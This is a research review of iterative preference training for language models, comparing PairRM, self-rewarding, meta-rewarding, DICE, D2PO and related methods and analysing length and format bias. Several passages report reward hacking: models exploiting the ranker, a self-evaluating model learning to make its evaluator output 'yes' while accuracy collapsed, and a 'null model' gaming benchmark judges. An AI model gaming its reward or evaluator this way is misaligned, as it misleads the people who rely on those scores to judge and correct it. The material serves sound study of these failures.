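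Some support for anchoring a model to its starting point comes from image generation. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) applies self-play to an image generator and varies how strongly training ties the model to its starting version and to the previous round's version. A mixture of both worked better than either alone. However, the scores come from learned preference models such as PickScore, so exploiting those models could also raise the scores.

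### Exploitation or instability

SPPO's later decline could mean that the model learned to exploit PairRM, or that repeated training damaged the model in ways that would also lower its PairRM scores. Long answers point to exploitation, since PairRM is known to score them higher. Reused prompts, very large updates and falling probabilities for both answers in a pair would point to training damage. Tang and colleagues suspect that PairRM's errors are the cause, but call this a hypothesis.

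The results omit PairRM's scores for rounds four to nine, which would help greatly in determining whether the model over-optimised PairRM or the training was at fault. PairRM could compare each round's model with the starting model on held-out prompts. The opponent should stay fixed because, with cyclic preferences, every model can beat its predecessor without any overall progress. If the model's win rate kept rising when judged by PairRM but fell when judged independently, the model was exploiting the ranker. If it fell under both judges, the problem was in the training.

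Wolf and colleagues made this kind of comparison in a simulation, tracking the small and large reward models' scores against KL divergence, usually over eight random seeds. Without accounting for KL, one method may look safer than another only because it has changed the trained model less. They also compared the full distributions of the two reward models' scores, since the averages can match even when the scores differ for the highest-scoring answers, which influence training most. That difference grew again at high KL in all four rounds, even with retraining.

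The best-of-16 test would also be useful here. If the answers PairRM picks from the round-nine model's samples still beat that model's ordinary answers, PairRM can still pick out better answers, and the training procedure is more likely to be at fault. If they don't, PairRM has stopped working on that model's answers.

These checks take little compute with a 0.4B ranker, and they still matter because researchers continue to use PairRM. Sun and colleagues labelled their pairs with it in 2025, and it was also the main oracle for RSPO and for S-SPPO, the variant that discounts preferences between similar answers, in work published in 2026. Using the same ranker makes new losses easier to compare with the 2024 results, but it also tunes each of them to that ranker's errors.

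## Labels from the trained model or from a discriminator trained with it

PairRM stays the same while the model it judges changes. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had the model grade its own answers instead of using an external ranker, so that its grading could improve along with its answers. Snorkel AI preferred an external ranker because customers' own experts could shape it. Later methods took the labels from the model's log-probabilities or from a second model trained alongside it.

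### A model that grades its own answers

Yuan and colleagues started from Llama 2 70B and fine-tuned it on examples from Open Assistant, a dataset of conversations that people wrote and ranked. About 3,200 examples pair an instruction with a good answer, and another 1,630 show how to grade an answer. A language model wrote these gradings, and the team kept those that agreed with the human rankings.

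The fine-tuned model samples four answers to each new prompt. It is then prompted to write a short justification and a score out of five for each answer, with one point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. Because the score can vary between attempts, the model grades each answer three times and the three scores are averaged. The answers with the highest and lowest averages form a DPO pair, unless they tie.

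The wording of the grading instruction matters a great deal. Before the model had seen any grading examples, it ordered 65.1% of pairs as people had with one prompt, and 26.6% with another that described five quality levels.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO, 3,964 pairs | DPO, 6,942 pairs |
| Raw win rate | 9.94% | 15.38% | 20.44% |
| Average length (characters) | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
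| Judge's agreement with human rankings | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| GSM8K | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |

Only the second and third rounds used the model's own labels. The raw win rate doubled over the three rounds, but the answers became 2.3 times as long. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may have contributed to the higher win rate. In a blind comparison on 50 prompts, the researchers themselves also preferred the later models.

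Most of the judge's improvement came before self-training began. The grading examples raised its agreement with people by 13.6 points, and the two rounds of self-training added 3.0. The loop also used an outside model, Anthropic's Claude 2, to compare successive checkpoints and decide when each round should stop.

Performance in mathematics and logical reasoning improved little. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) describes poor performance in mathematics as a general weakness of these methods and has the model judge individual steps of a solution instead.

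### Training the judge as well

Yuan and colleagues' DPO pairs contain only answers, so any gain in the model's judging is a side effect. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) adds pairs of gradings. Llama-3-8B-Instruct grades each of its answers 11 times. For the answer whose scores vary most, it also acts as a "meta-judge" and compares the gradings two at a time. The best and worst gradings become a DPO pair for training the model as a judge.

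The method also controls length. It treats answers near the top score as equally good and chooses the shortest, and it rejects the longest of those near the bottom. If scores range from 3.8 to 4.8, under the setting used in the last round, the chosen answer is the shortest one scoring at least 4.4 and the rejected answer is the longest one scoring at most 4.2.

| | LC win rate, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Length, round 4 |
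|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rewarding with length control | 26.93% | 30.38% | 34.87% | 35.49% | 2,005 |
| Meta-rewarding | 27.85% | 32.66% | 35.45% | 39.44% | 2,003 |

The 8B model's LC win rate rose from 22.9% to 39.4% without its responses growing much more verbose. SPPO had achieved about the same result with PairRM, taking the same starting model to 38.8%. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* calls SPPO's oracle a strong external reward model, but PairRM has only a twentieth of the parameters of the model that judges itself here. PairRM also takes much less compute to run, since each meta-rewarding round requires about 385,000 written gradings from an 8B model, before any comparisons between gradings.

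There is only weak evidence that training the judge caused the extra gain. Meta-rewarding's lead over plain self-rewarding grew from 0.6 points in round three to 4.0 in round four, although only the first two rounds trained the judge. When each model picked its own best and worst answers, GPT-4 agreed with 64.5% of the meta-rewarding model's choices after four rounds and 64.4% of the self-rewarding model's.

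Judge training stopped after two rounds because the meta-judge had developed biases. It chose the grading with the higher score 63% of the time before training and 98% after one round. Training on those verdicts raised the average score the judge gave from 4.1 to over 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to separate good answers from better ones.

### The log-ratio as a reward

A model that has been through DPO already contains a reward of sorts, because its log-ratio to the reference model can score any new answer. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, use this score to label the next round's pairs. Their method, DICE, subtracts a penalty for length:

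$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\Delta_{\pi_\theta}(y) - \alpha\,|y|$$

Here $\Delta_{\pi_\theta}(y)$ is the answer's log-ratio between the trained model and its reference, $|y|$ is the answer's length in characters, and α sets the size of the penalty. The team samples 16 answers per prompt and pairs the highest-scoring one with the lowest. Without the penalty, chosen answers were on average 1,031 characters longer than rejected ones. An automatic search found the α that brought the average gap closest to zero. At α = 0.023 the gap was −21 characters, and an answer 100 characters longer than another needed a log-ratio reward 2.3 higher to get the same score.

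After one round on a DPO-trained version of Zephyr, adding the penalty raised the LC win rate from 13.3% to 18.9% and shortened answers from 2,570 to 2,109 characters. Doubling α cut the answers to 876 characters and lowered the win rate to 14.4%.

To guard against errors in its own labels, DICE also mixes in some UltraFeedback pairs from the original DPO run. These pairs make up half the training data for Zephyr and a tenth for Llama. The table compares DICE with prompting the same models to grade their own answers.

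| LC win rate | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, DICE | 12.69% | 19.03% | 20.71% | 14.02% |
| Zephyr, grading by prompt | 12.69% | 15.36% | 14.14% | 13.95% |
| Llama-3-8B-DPO, DICE | 18.20% | 25.08% | 27.55% | 20.61% |
| Llama-3-8B-DPO, grading by prompt | 18.20% | 20.30% | 21.80% | 16.86% |

On Arena-Hard, with the open model Mistral Large as judge, two rounds of DICE raised Zephyr's score from 10.2% to 18.5% and Llama's from 22.3% to 39.1%. Chen and colleagues chose β and the share of old pairs by AlpacaEval score, which biases the AlpacaEval results upward but not the Arena-Hard results.

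The third round undid most of the gain. Chen and colleagues suspect that reusing the same prompts was partly to blame. The method's own mathematics suggests another reason. If a round of DPO reproduced the reward $r_t$ behind its labels exactly, the next round's reward, before any new length penalty, would be

$$r_{t+1}(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_t(y)}{\pi_{t-1}(y)} = r_t(y) + \text{constant}$$

The constant doesn't affect the ranking, so the new round would apply the old preferences again. Real training is less exact, but DICE is still more like a frozen ranker than it appears, because only the old pairs correct the original reward in its loop.

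How good that reward is depends on the test. On 500 pairs of Zephyr's own answers, it agreed with GPT-4o 69.8% of the time. A conventional reward model trained from the same starting model on the same data agreed 62.4% of the time, and one trained on 555,000 comparisons agreed 65.6% of the time. But *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) found that DPO's reward consistently did worse than explicitly trained reward models of 2 to 7 billion parameters.

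Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, traced the weakness to the log-ratio's dependence on wording. Raising one answer's log-ratio can leave a paraphrase's log-ratio unchanged or even lower it. In their tests on six models, log-ratio rewards performed worse than conventional ones on paraphrased or translated answers, but as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code. Zephyr's own answers are close in wording to those used to train its log-ratios, which may explain DICE's good result with that model.

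### A discriminator that keeps learning

*D2PO* (Singhal, Lambert and colleagues, 2024) keeps a separate judge but retrains it as the policy changes. This discriminator is a Bradley-Terry reward model that labels large numbers of new answer pairs for DPO. At intervals, a person or a stronger model labels a small batch. Both the discriminator and the policy train on that batch, but only the policy trains on the discriminator's labels.

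Experiments on artificial tasks with a known correct reward show why this can help. The accuracy of a frozen reward model fell during training, at times to about 50%, no better than guessing, while the retrained discriminator kept its accuracy or improved. On a more realistic chat task, the advantage was smaller and came mainly early in training, and LC win rates on AlpacaEval showed no consistent pattern.

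For one chat run, Singhal and colleagues paid $60 for 500 new GPT-4 labels, or 12 cents each. Labelling 60,000 pairs at that rate would cost $7,200, so using the discriminator is much cheaper than having GPT-4 label every pair, though PairRM needs no new labels.

Bai and colleagues compared the two approaches while testing COPO, their exploration method. They ran three rounds of online DPO with PairRM, then replaced PairRM with a D2PO discriminator.

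| LC win rate | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online DPO with PairRM | 20.53% | 22.12% | 22.19% |
| D2PO | 20.10% | 21.95% | 22.03% |

The results are about the same. Bai and colleagues conclude that a small ready-made reward model can be more efficient in practice. This is plausible because using one avoids collecting new labels and training a second model, but they report no running times or labelling costs.

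The comparison is weaker because the scores don't fit the reported model. They say they used Llama-3-8B-Instruct for D2PO, but the PairRM row exactly matches their Zephyr results, whereas Llama with PairRM scored 33.2% after three rounds. D2PO probably ran on Zephyr too, because its score of 22.0% would put Llama below its untrained score of 22.9%.

The setup also favours PairRM. In each round, PairRM ranks one new answer against two existing UltraFeedback answers, so every training pair contains at least one answer from a dataset PairRM had trained on. A discriminator is more useful when both answers are new and the model has changed a lot since the start of training.

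### What exploration added with PairRM

COPO's bonus for rare answers is an extra term in the DPO objective:

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\frac{1}{\sqrt{N(x,y)+\lambda}}\right]$$

$N$ is an estimate of how often the model has produced something like this answer to this prompt, α sets the weight of the bonus, and λ is a small constant. Exact repeats are too rare to count, so a small network estimates $N$ from random coin flips. Each occurrence of an answer gets a new set of flips, each +1 or −1, and the network learns to predict them from the language model's internal representation. The network can match the flips for an answer seen once, but for one seen four times, the best prediction is the average of four flips. The square of that average is 1/4 on average, so a smaller output indicates a more familiar answer.

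After three rounds with PairRM, COPO's exploration bonus raised Zephyr's LC win rate from 22.2% to 26.9% and Llama's from 33.2% to 35.5%, though the Llama gain is within the sampling error. The GSM8K results give no sign that exploration led the models to answers that PairRM misjudges, since COPO finished 3.8 points above online DPO on Zephyr and level with it on Llama. Replacing PairRM with ArmoRM raised Llama's LC win rate under COPO from 35.5% to 41.8%, more than twice the gain from the bonus.

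### What each design needs

| | Before the loop | During each round |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed PairRM | A ranker that someone has already trained | Comparisons by a 0.4B model |
| Self-rewarding | Human-ranked examples and a model able to grade | Several written gradings per answer |
| Meta-rewarding | The same | 11 gradings per answer, plus comparisons of gradings |
| DICE | A completed DPO run, its reference model and its preference pairs | Log-probabilities from two models |
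| D2PO | About 1,600 labelled pairs | New labels from people or a strong model, and retraining of the discriminator |

All of these designs need outside judgement. Self-rewarding and DICE use it at the start, and D2PO keeps collecting more. DICE's labels take the least compute after PairRM's, but Chen and colleagues warn that a poor initial DPO run can make the whole process collapse.

### How errors feed back

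When the judge and the policy share parameters, an update that changes the answers also changes how they are judged. Singhal and colleagues tested this by replacing the separate discriminator with the policy's log-ratios. Training failed to converge on two of four artificial tasks and went badly on a third. It did best on the fourth, where the correct reward was itself a difference in log-probabilities. They suspect that the policy learned from wrong labels and then made worse judgements, whereas a separate discriminator learned only from trusted labels.

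*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) gives theoretical guarantees for a simple version of self-rewarding, in which an answer's reward is its log-probability under the current model. Suppose the model gives one answer a probability of 60% and a second answer 40%. If each round fits this reward exactly with β = 1, it squares the probabilities and rescales them, so the first answer rises to 69% after one round and 84% after two. This helps if the more likely answer is usually the better one, but if that answer is wrong, training makes the model even more likely to give it.

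*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports a longer run with a self-evaluating model on reasoning problems. Accuracy rose and then collapsed while the reward kept increasing, apparently because the model had learned to write answers that made its evaluator output "yes". Giving the evaluator the correct answer for 1% of prompts prevented the collapse.

Retraining a separate judge doesn't remove the problem either. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) argues that by the time retraining stops a reward model from overrating one kind of answer, the policy has already shifted to another kind that the model overrates. In *Alignment Tampering* (2026), repeated retraining had largely stopped a bias from growing by the fifth round, but response quality also improved more slowly because the biased answers tended to be the better ones.

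## How much of the gain was length and format

On Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, correcting for length removes between a quarter and three fifths of the AlpacaEval gains from training on PairRM's labels. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it removes little, and it increases the gain for SimPO. None of the teams measured how much of the gain came from format, such as lists and bold text.

The table compares each final model with the same team's score for the starting model. PairRM supplied the labels in every run.

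| Run | Raw gain | LC gain | Raw gain minus LC gain | Change in length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, SimPO | 15.2 | 18.7 | −3.5 | −95 (−5%) |
| Llama-3, SPPO | 17.3 | 15.9 | 1.4 | +167 (+9%) |
| Mistral, SimPO | 20.1 | 15.0 | 5.1 | +517 (+31%) |
| Mistral, SPPO | 16.3 | 11.4 | 4.9 | +487 (+29%) |
| Mistral, Snorkel's DPO | 15.5 | 9.3 | 6.2 | +1,060 (+63%) |
| Mistral, DPO rerun | 8.7 | 5.2 | 3.5 | +513 (+31%) |
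| Mistral, iterative IPO | 7.8 | 3.0 | 4.8 | +1,084 (+65%) |

The LC gain and the raw gain are separate measurements, so dividing the first by the second doesn't show how much of an improvement was real and how much was due to length. The ratio is 60% for Snorkel, but it is 123% for SimPO on Llama, which is too large to be a share of the raw gain.

Some of the difference also comes from the starting model. Untrained Mistral wrote short answers, so its LC win rate was 2.4 points above its raw one. Snorkel's model wrote long answers, and its LC win rate was 3.8 points below its raw one. So 2.4 of the 6.2 points in the table came from the model no longer losing raw wins because its answers were short, which is hard to call exploitation.

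The length correction in the LC win rate may also remove some real quality. Its regression estimates the effect of length from whether a model wins more often on prompts where its answer is longer relative to the reference, and those longer answers may contain more useful content. The estimated effect levels off as answers get longer, which may be why the difference is about the same for IPO as for SPPO, though IPO added more than twice as many characters.

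Comparing two DPO models gives a more direct estimate of how much length raised the win rate. Meng and colleagues trained a one-pass DPO model from Mistral and ran it on AlpacaEval at Snorkel's sampling temperature. Its LC win rate is almost the same as Snorkel's, but Snorkel's answers are 928 characters longer and its raw win rate is 5.3 points higher. If the LC rates are right, the extra length added about five points to the raw win rate without improving quality. This estimate is rough because the training settings also differed.

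### Do people also prefer the longer answers?

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, argue that GPT-4 Turbo rewards the amount of information in an answer rather than its length. They split quality into "desirability", which includes correctness and consistency, and "information mass", which they measure by conditional entropy and which tends to grow with length. When they repeated GPT-4's answer three times, it lost to the single copy. Answers padded with broad, unrelated details also lost.

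Hu and colleagues' benchmark, AdapAlpaca, controls length before the comparison instead of correcting for it afterwards. GPT-4 wrote reference answers in five length bands, from 0–200 words to 800–1,000 words, and the judge compares each test answer with the reference from the same band. To check the benchmark, they had GPT-4 answer under three different instructions and also asked people to vote. All figures are win rates.

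| Instruction to GPT-4 | People, ordinary reference | Raw | LC | People, length-matched reference | AdapAlpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| Be detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% | 56.0% | 55.4% |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% | 58.9% | 57.8% |

The LC win rate estimates how often a model would win at equal length, so it should be compared with human votes on length-matched answers. The gaps are then 5.6, 1.9 and 9.5 points, and the largest is for the answers people liked best, which the LC win rate underrates. Hu and colleagues found gaps of 7 to 24 points and concluded that the LC win rate is badly misaligned with human judgement, but they used votes against the ordinary reference, which isn't quite a fair comparison. People also preferred detailed answers to ordinary ones, so when the correction lowers a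 long-winded model's score, it could be partly penalizing something users want.

Hu and colleagues then used AdapAlpaca to test Tülu 2, a family of open chat models, before and after DPO. DPO made the answers about 40% longer.

| Model size | Gain on AlpacaEval (raw) | Gain on AdapAlpaca | Fraction remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 4.7 | 3.2 | 68% |
| 13B | 6.5 | 5.1 | 79% |
| 70B | 8.3 | 7.0 | 84% |

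These fractions are similar to the figure of about 70% for SPPO on Mistral, whose answers became 29% longer. None of the Tülu models were trained on PairRM's labels, though, so their results only show what DPO and length can do in general.

### IPO and the ranker

The strongest evidence that a model exploited PairRM comes from Wu and colleagues' iterative IPO runs, in which PairRM ranked each new model above the last while the length-controlled win rate fell.

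| | LC win rate | Raw win rate | Average length | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 17.11% | 14.72% | 1,676 | 65.74% |
| Round 1 | 23.78% | 20.77% | 1,693 | 66.52% |
| Round 2 | 21.08% | 23.38% | 2,660 | 64.66% |
| Round 3 | 20.06% | 22.47% | 2,760 | 64.72% |

The first round improved the model without making its answers noticeably longer. In the second round, the average answer grew by 967 characters and the raw win rate rose by 2.6 points, but the length-controlled (LC) win rate fell by 2.7 points. Both win rates fell in the third round.

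Wu and colleagues say PairRM came to prefer IPO over SPPO in round three because it favors long answers, but length can't be the whole reason. In round two, IPO's answers were already 641 characters longer than SPPO's, and PairRM still preferred SPPO. Between rounds two and three, SPPO's answers grew slightly more than IPO's did. IPO training may have increased some other feature that PairRM overrates, but nobody has examined the answers for one.

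The paper also reports inconsistent results for IPO. Its text gives an LC win rate of 25.45% and a length of 2,654 characters, but neither figure appears in its table. If the text described the final model, IPO would have gained 8.3 LC points instead of 3.0, and there would be no decline to explain. The six standard tests support the table, since their average also dropped after round one.

### Why the ranker is not the whole explanation

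PairRM's best-of-16 picks from the starting Mistral model were 147 characters shorter than ordinary answers, which suggests that it doesn't simply prefer long answers. This doesn't fully settle what the training labels reward, because the length of the rejected answer matters too.

Meng and colleagues describe the chosen and rejected answers in their PairRM-labelled Mistral data as comparable in length, though they give no figures. Results with a length-normalised version of DPO support this. Length normalisation raised one Mistral model's LC win rate from 15.1% to 21.0% on UltraFeedback's original pairs, where chosen answers tend to be longer, but lowered another's score by five points on the PairRM-labelled pairs. If the PairRM labels had strongly favoured long answers, it should have helped there too.

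Models trained on the same labels with different losses also gave answers of very different lengths. Meng and colleagues used one set of Mistral answers and PairRM labels for all nine models below.

| Loss | Average length | Change from start | Raw win rate | LC win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-DPO | 1,784 | +6% | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| DPO | 1,808 | +8% | 24.9% | 26.8% |
| KTO | 1,901 | +13% | 23.6% | 24.5% |
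| RRHF | 1,927 | +15% | 24.8% | 25.3% |
| ORPO | 2,022 | +21% | 24.9% | 24.5% |
| IPO | 2,024 | +21% | 20.3% | 20.3% |
| SLiC-HF | 2,088 | +25% | 24.6% | 24.1% |
| SimPO | 2,193 | +31% | 34.8% | 32.1% |
| CPO | 3,245 | +94% | 28.8% | 23.8% |

CPO is the outlier, ranking second of the nine by raw win rate but second to last by LC win rate. It also has the highest Arena-Hard score, 22.6% against SimPO's 21.0%. Meng and colleagues suspect that Arena-Hard favors long answers because it has no length correction.

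All nine losses made Mistral's answers longer, so the labels or the starting model must have contributed to the increase. But six of the nine losses made Llama's answers shorter, also with PairRM's labels, so training on those labels doesn't lengthen every model's answers.

Repeated training seems to affect answer length more than any single set of labels does. After one round, the DPO, IPO and SPPO models that Wu and colleagues trained wrote answers only 1% to 11% longer than the starting model's. After three rounds, the answers were 29% to 65% longer. Chen and colleagues, who developed DICE, explain that such growth can build up because training makes long answers more common when a long answer wins, and the next round samples its pairs from a model that already writes longer answers.

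A further test, in *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2025), compared PairRM's labels with labels from the trained model itself. It started from a Mistral model that had been through DPO on 10,000 UltraFeedback pairs and wrote answers of 1,409 characters. The model then went through four rounds of DPO, each with 5,000 new prompts and two answers per prompt. Answers grew to 1,709 characters with PairRM as the oracle and to 2,412 with SPA, which labels pairs by the model's own log-ratios. The PairRM run used a β of 0.01 and the SPA run 0.1. A lower β lets the model move further from its reference, so this difference is unlikely to explain why the answers stayed shorter with PairRM.

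### How the loss can favour long answers

*One Goal, Many Challenges* (2025) describes two explanations for why DPO tends to produce long answers: the preferred answers in the training data are often longer, and the loss itself may depend on length.

The second explanation starts from the fact that DPO adds up an answer's log-ratio token by token. Let $\rho_t$ be the log-ratio of token $t$, and let $T_w$ and $T_l$ be the numbers of tokens in the chosen and rejected answers. The DPO loss then depends on

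$$\beta\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{T_w}\rho_t(y_w) - \sum_{t=1}^{T_l}\rho_t(y_l)\Big)$$

If training raises the log-probability of every token in both answers by 0.01, the model has learned nothing about which answer is better. But DPO sums these increases over each answer, so a chosen answer of 400 tokens gains 4 and a rejected answer of 200 tokens gains 2. With β = 0.1, the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.598, as if the model had learned the preference. If the lengths are reversed, the loss rises to 0.798.

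In *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of length by training Tülu 2 13B with DPO on two sets of 27,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. The chosen answer was always longer in one set and always shorter in the other. Before this training, the model averaged 49.7% on five tests with fixed answers. Training on the set with longer chosen answers raised the average to 51.0%. Training on the set with shorter ones lowered it to 40.6%, and accuracy on a test of following exact instructions fell from 37% to 6%.

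Lu and colleagues' alternative, SamPO, randomly samples the same number of tokens from both answers before adding up the log-ratios. On the pairs with shorter winners it scored 49.7%, so most of the collapse came from the loss and not from bad pairs. Its effect on length was smaller. Training on all of UltraFeedback lengthened Tülu's answers from 262 to 372 tokens with DPO and to 339 with SamPO, so 70% of the growth remained. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers stayed at about 420 tokens even with ordinary DPO. Lu and colleagues think its more thorough earlier training made it stable, which would also help explain why PairRM's labels lengthened Mistral's answers much more than Llama's.

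Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, offer a derivation. They differentiate the DPO loss with respect to the probability of each answer and find that

$$\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \pi_\theta(y_w)}\right| \Big/ \left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \pi_\theta(y_l)}\right| = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l)}{\pi_\theta(y_w)}$$

An answer's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so a long answer has a tiny probability. When the chosen answer is the longer one, the ratio of the rejected answer's probability to the chosen answer's is therefore very large, and Liu and colleagues infer that DPO mainly raises the probability of the chosen answer.

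The formula is correct, but the inference is too strong. Training adjusts the model's parameters, not the probabilities directly, and the gradient of a probability is that probability times the gradient of its logarithm:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\pi_\theta(y) = \pi_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)$$

The tiny probability therefore cancels, and DPO gives both answers in a pair the same weight, whatever their lengths. But the gradient of a log-probability is a sum over tokens, so a 400-token answer contributes twice as many terms as a 200-token one. Meng and colleagues give this as the reason long answers can dominate DPO training.

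That effect alone would make DPO push long rejected answers down as hard as it pushes long chosen answers up. Liu and colleagues separately argue that the two don't cancel, because raising the probability of a long answer makes long answers more common, while lowering it can move the model to a different long answer. This would lengthen answers even if the labels had no length bias, though their experiments don't isolate this effect.

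Their remedy, LD-DPO, gives less weight to the tokens in the longer answer that run past the length of the shorter one. It produced answers 10% to 40% shorter than DPO's. They also found that stronger models were less sensitive to length during DPO, which again fits the difference between Llama and Mistral.

Length normalisation has less predictable effects. Meng and colleagues report that it usually shortens SimPO's answers, by up to 25%. On Mistral with PairRM's labels, however, removing the normalisation made answers 6% shorter on AlpacaEval and 26% longer on Arena-Hard.

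The newest test, *BA-DPO* (2026), used MultiPref, a dataset of human comparisons. DPO made answers 96 tokens longer than the reference model's at 0.5B parameters and 68 tokens longer at 8B, so answers can grow longer without a small ranker or GPT-4's labels. The older remedies did poorly. R-DPO removed 77% to 89% of the growth but left the model preferring the shorter answer in a pair, and SamPO's answers were longer than DPO's. At 8B, the automatic judge ranked the methods in order of answer length, so its scores couldn't show whether any method had improved the answers. *BA-DPO* also points out that length has no natural target, because the longer answer is sometimes better.

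With PairRM as the oracle, Kim and colleagues tried two ways to shorten answers. Subtracting a length penalty from the reward reduced the average length from 1,709 to 1,689 characters, and R-DPO reduced it to 1,613. Neither improved the length-controlled (LC) win rate.

### Format

The length-control regression doesn't remove the judge's other biases, so the LC win rate can rise without the answers getting better. If a model learns to write every answer as a list with bold headings, and the judge prefers such lists, its LC win rate rises. A more confident tone could raise it too.

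*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) tested a "null model" that gives the same irrelevant text in reply to every instruction. The null model reached an LC win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, and scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard and 9.55 on MT-Bench. The best Llama model trained with PairRM's labels had an LC win rate of 44.7%. The attack targets the benchmarks' judges and doesn't involve PairRM. The PairRM-trained models probably didn't learn anything like it, since GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts weren't used in their training, but the attack shows that a high LC win rate doesn't prove a model's answers are good.

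Ordinary formatting is a more likely source of inflated scores. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) found strong preferences for lists, links, bold text and emojis in human raters, in GPT-4 and in top-ranking reward models on RewardBench. Biased examples making up less than 1% of the training data were enough to give a reward model a significant bias. Best-of-n sampling and online iterative DPO then exploited the bias easily, because changing an answer's format is usually easier than improving its content.

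PairRM was not a top-ranking model on RewardBench, so this evidence is about similar judges rather than PairRM itself. PairRM may still share the weakness, since it was trained partly on GPT-4's ratings and did poorly on pairs where the worse answer looks attractive. Hu and colleagues list formatting among the biases that AdapAlpaca doesn't address, so matching answers for length wouldn't reveal a formatting bias.

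An example from Meng and colleagues shows how hard it is to separate format from quality. A user asks what language people in Argentina speak. The Llama model trained with SimPO on PairRM's labels names Spanish and its local dialect, then describes three features of the dialect in a numbered list with headings. GPT-4 Turbo gives much the same information in a plain paragraph. Meng and colleagues consider the Llama answer better formatted and easier to read, but a user who wanted one word might disagree. They don't show how the model answered before this training, so it may already have been writing lists like this.

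Among the studies covered here, only Kim and colleagues measured a change in style with PairRM in the training loop. They describe preferences along five dimensions, each with five possible values: style, tone, harmlessness, background knowledge and informativeness. The values for style are clarity, conciseness, format, vividness and consistency. They used GPT-4o to identify the most prominent features of each model's answers, then compared the distribution of these features with that of the model before the four rounds of training. The distribution moved steadily away from its starting point under iterative DPO with PairRM. It also did so under SPA, so the drift isn't specific to PairRM. The drift isn't necessarily harmful, since a model that becomes clearer would also move.

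Their method, PFP, is meant to hold the distribution steady. GPT-4o first infers which features decided each of the 10,000 original preferences. Classifiers learn to predict suitable features for new prompts, and a further step adjusts the predictions so that their overall mix matches the original one. A system prompt then specifies the features the model should aim for. PFP labels its pairs by log-ratios, as SPA does, so SPA is a better comparison for it than the PairRM run.

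| | LC win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO with PairRM | 13.1% | 1,709 |
| SPA | 14.2% | 2,412 |
| PFP with random features | 11.6% | 1,211 |
| PFP with predicted features | 12.5% | 1,226 |
| PFP with predicted features and adjusted mix | 15.2% | 1,187 |

PFP halved the length of SPA's answers without lowering the LC win rate. But the answers were almost as short when the features were random, so the system prompts must account for most of the shortening, rather than the preservation of people's original preferences. With 805 prompts, the two-point gap between full PFP and the PairRM run is within sampling error.

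Kim and colleagues found larger differences on HHH, where they measured how often each model's log-ratios agreed with human choices. Under PFP, agreement rose from 47% to 73% on harmlessness and from 63% to 81% on honesty. Under iterative DPO with PairRM, it fell notably on both. PairRM tends to rank compliance above refusal, which could explain the fall in harmlessness, but SPA also declined, and it did not use PairRM.
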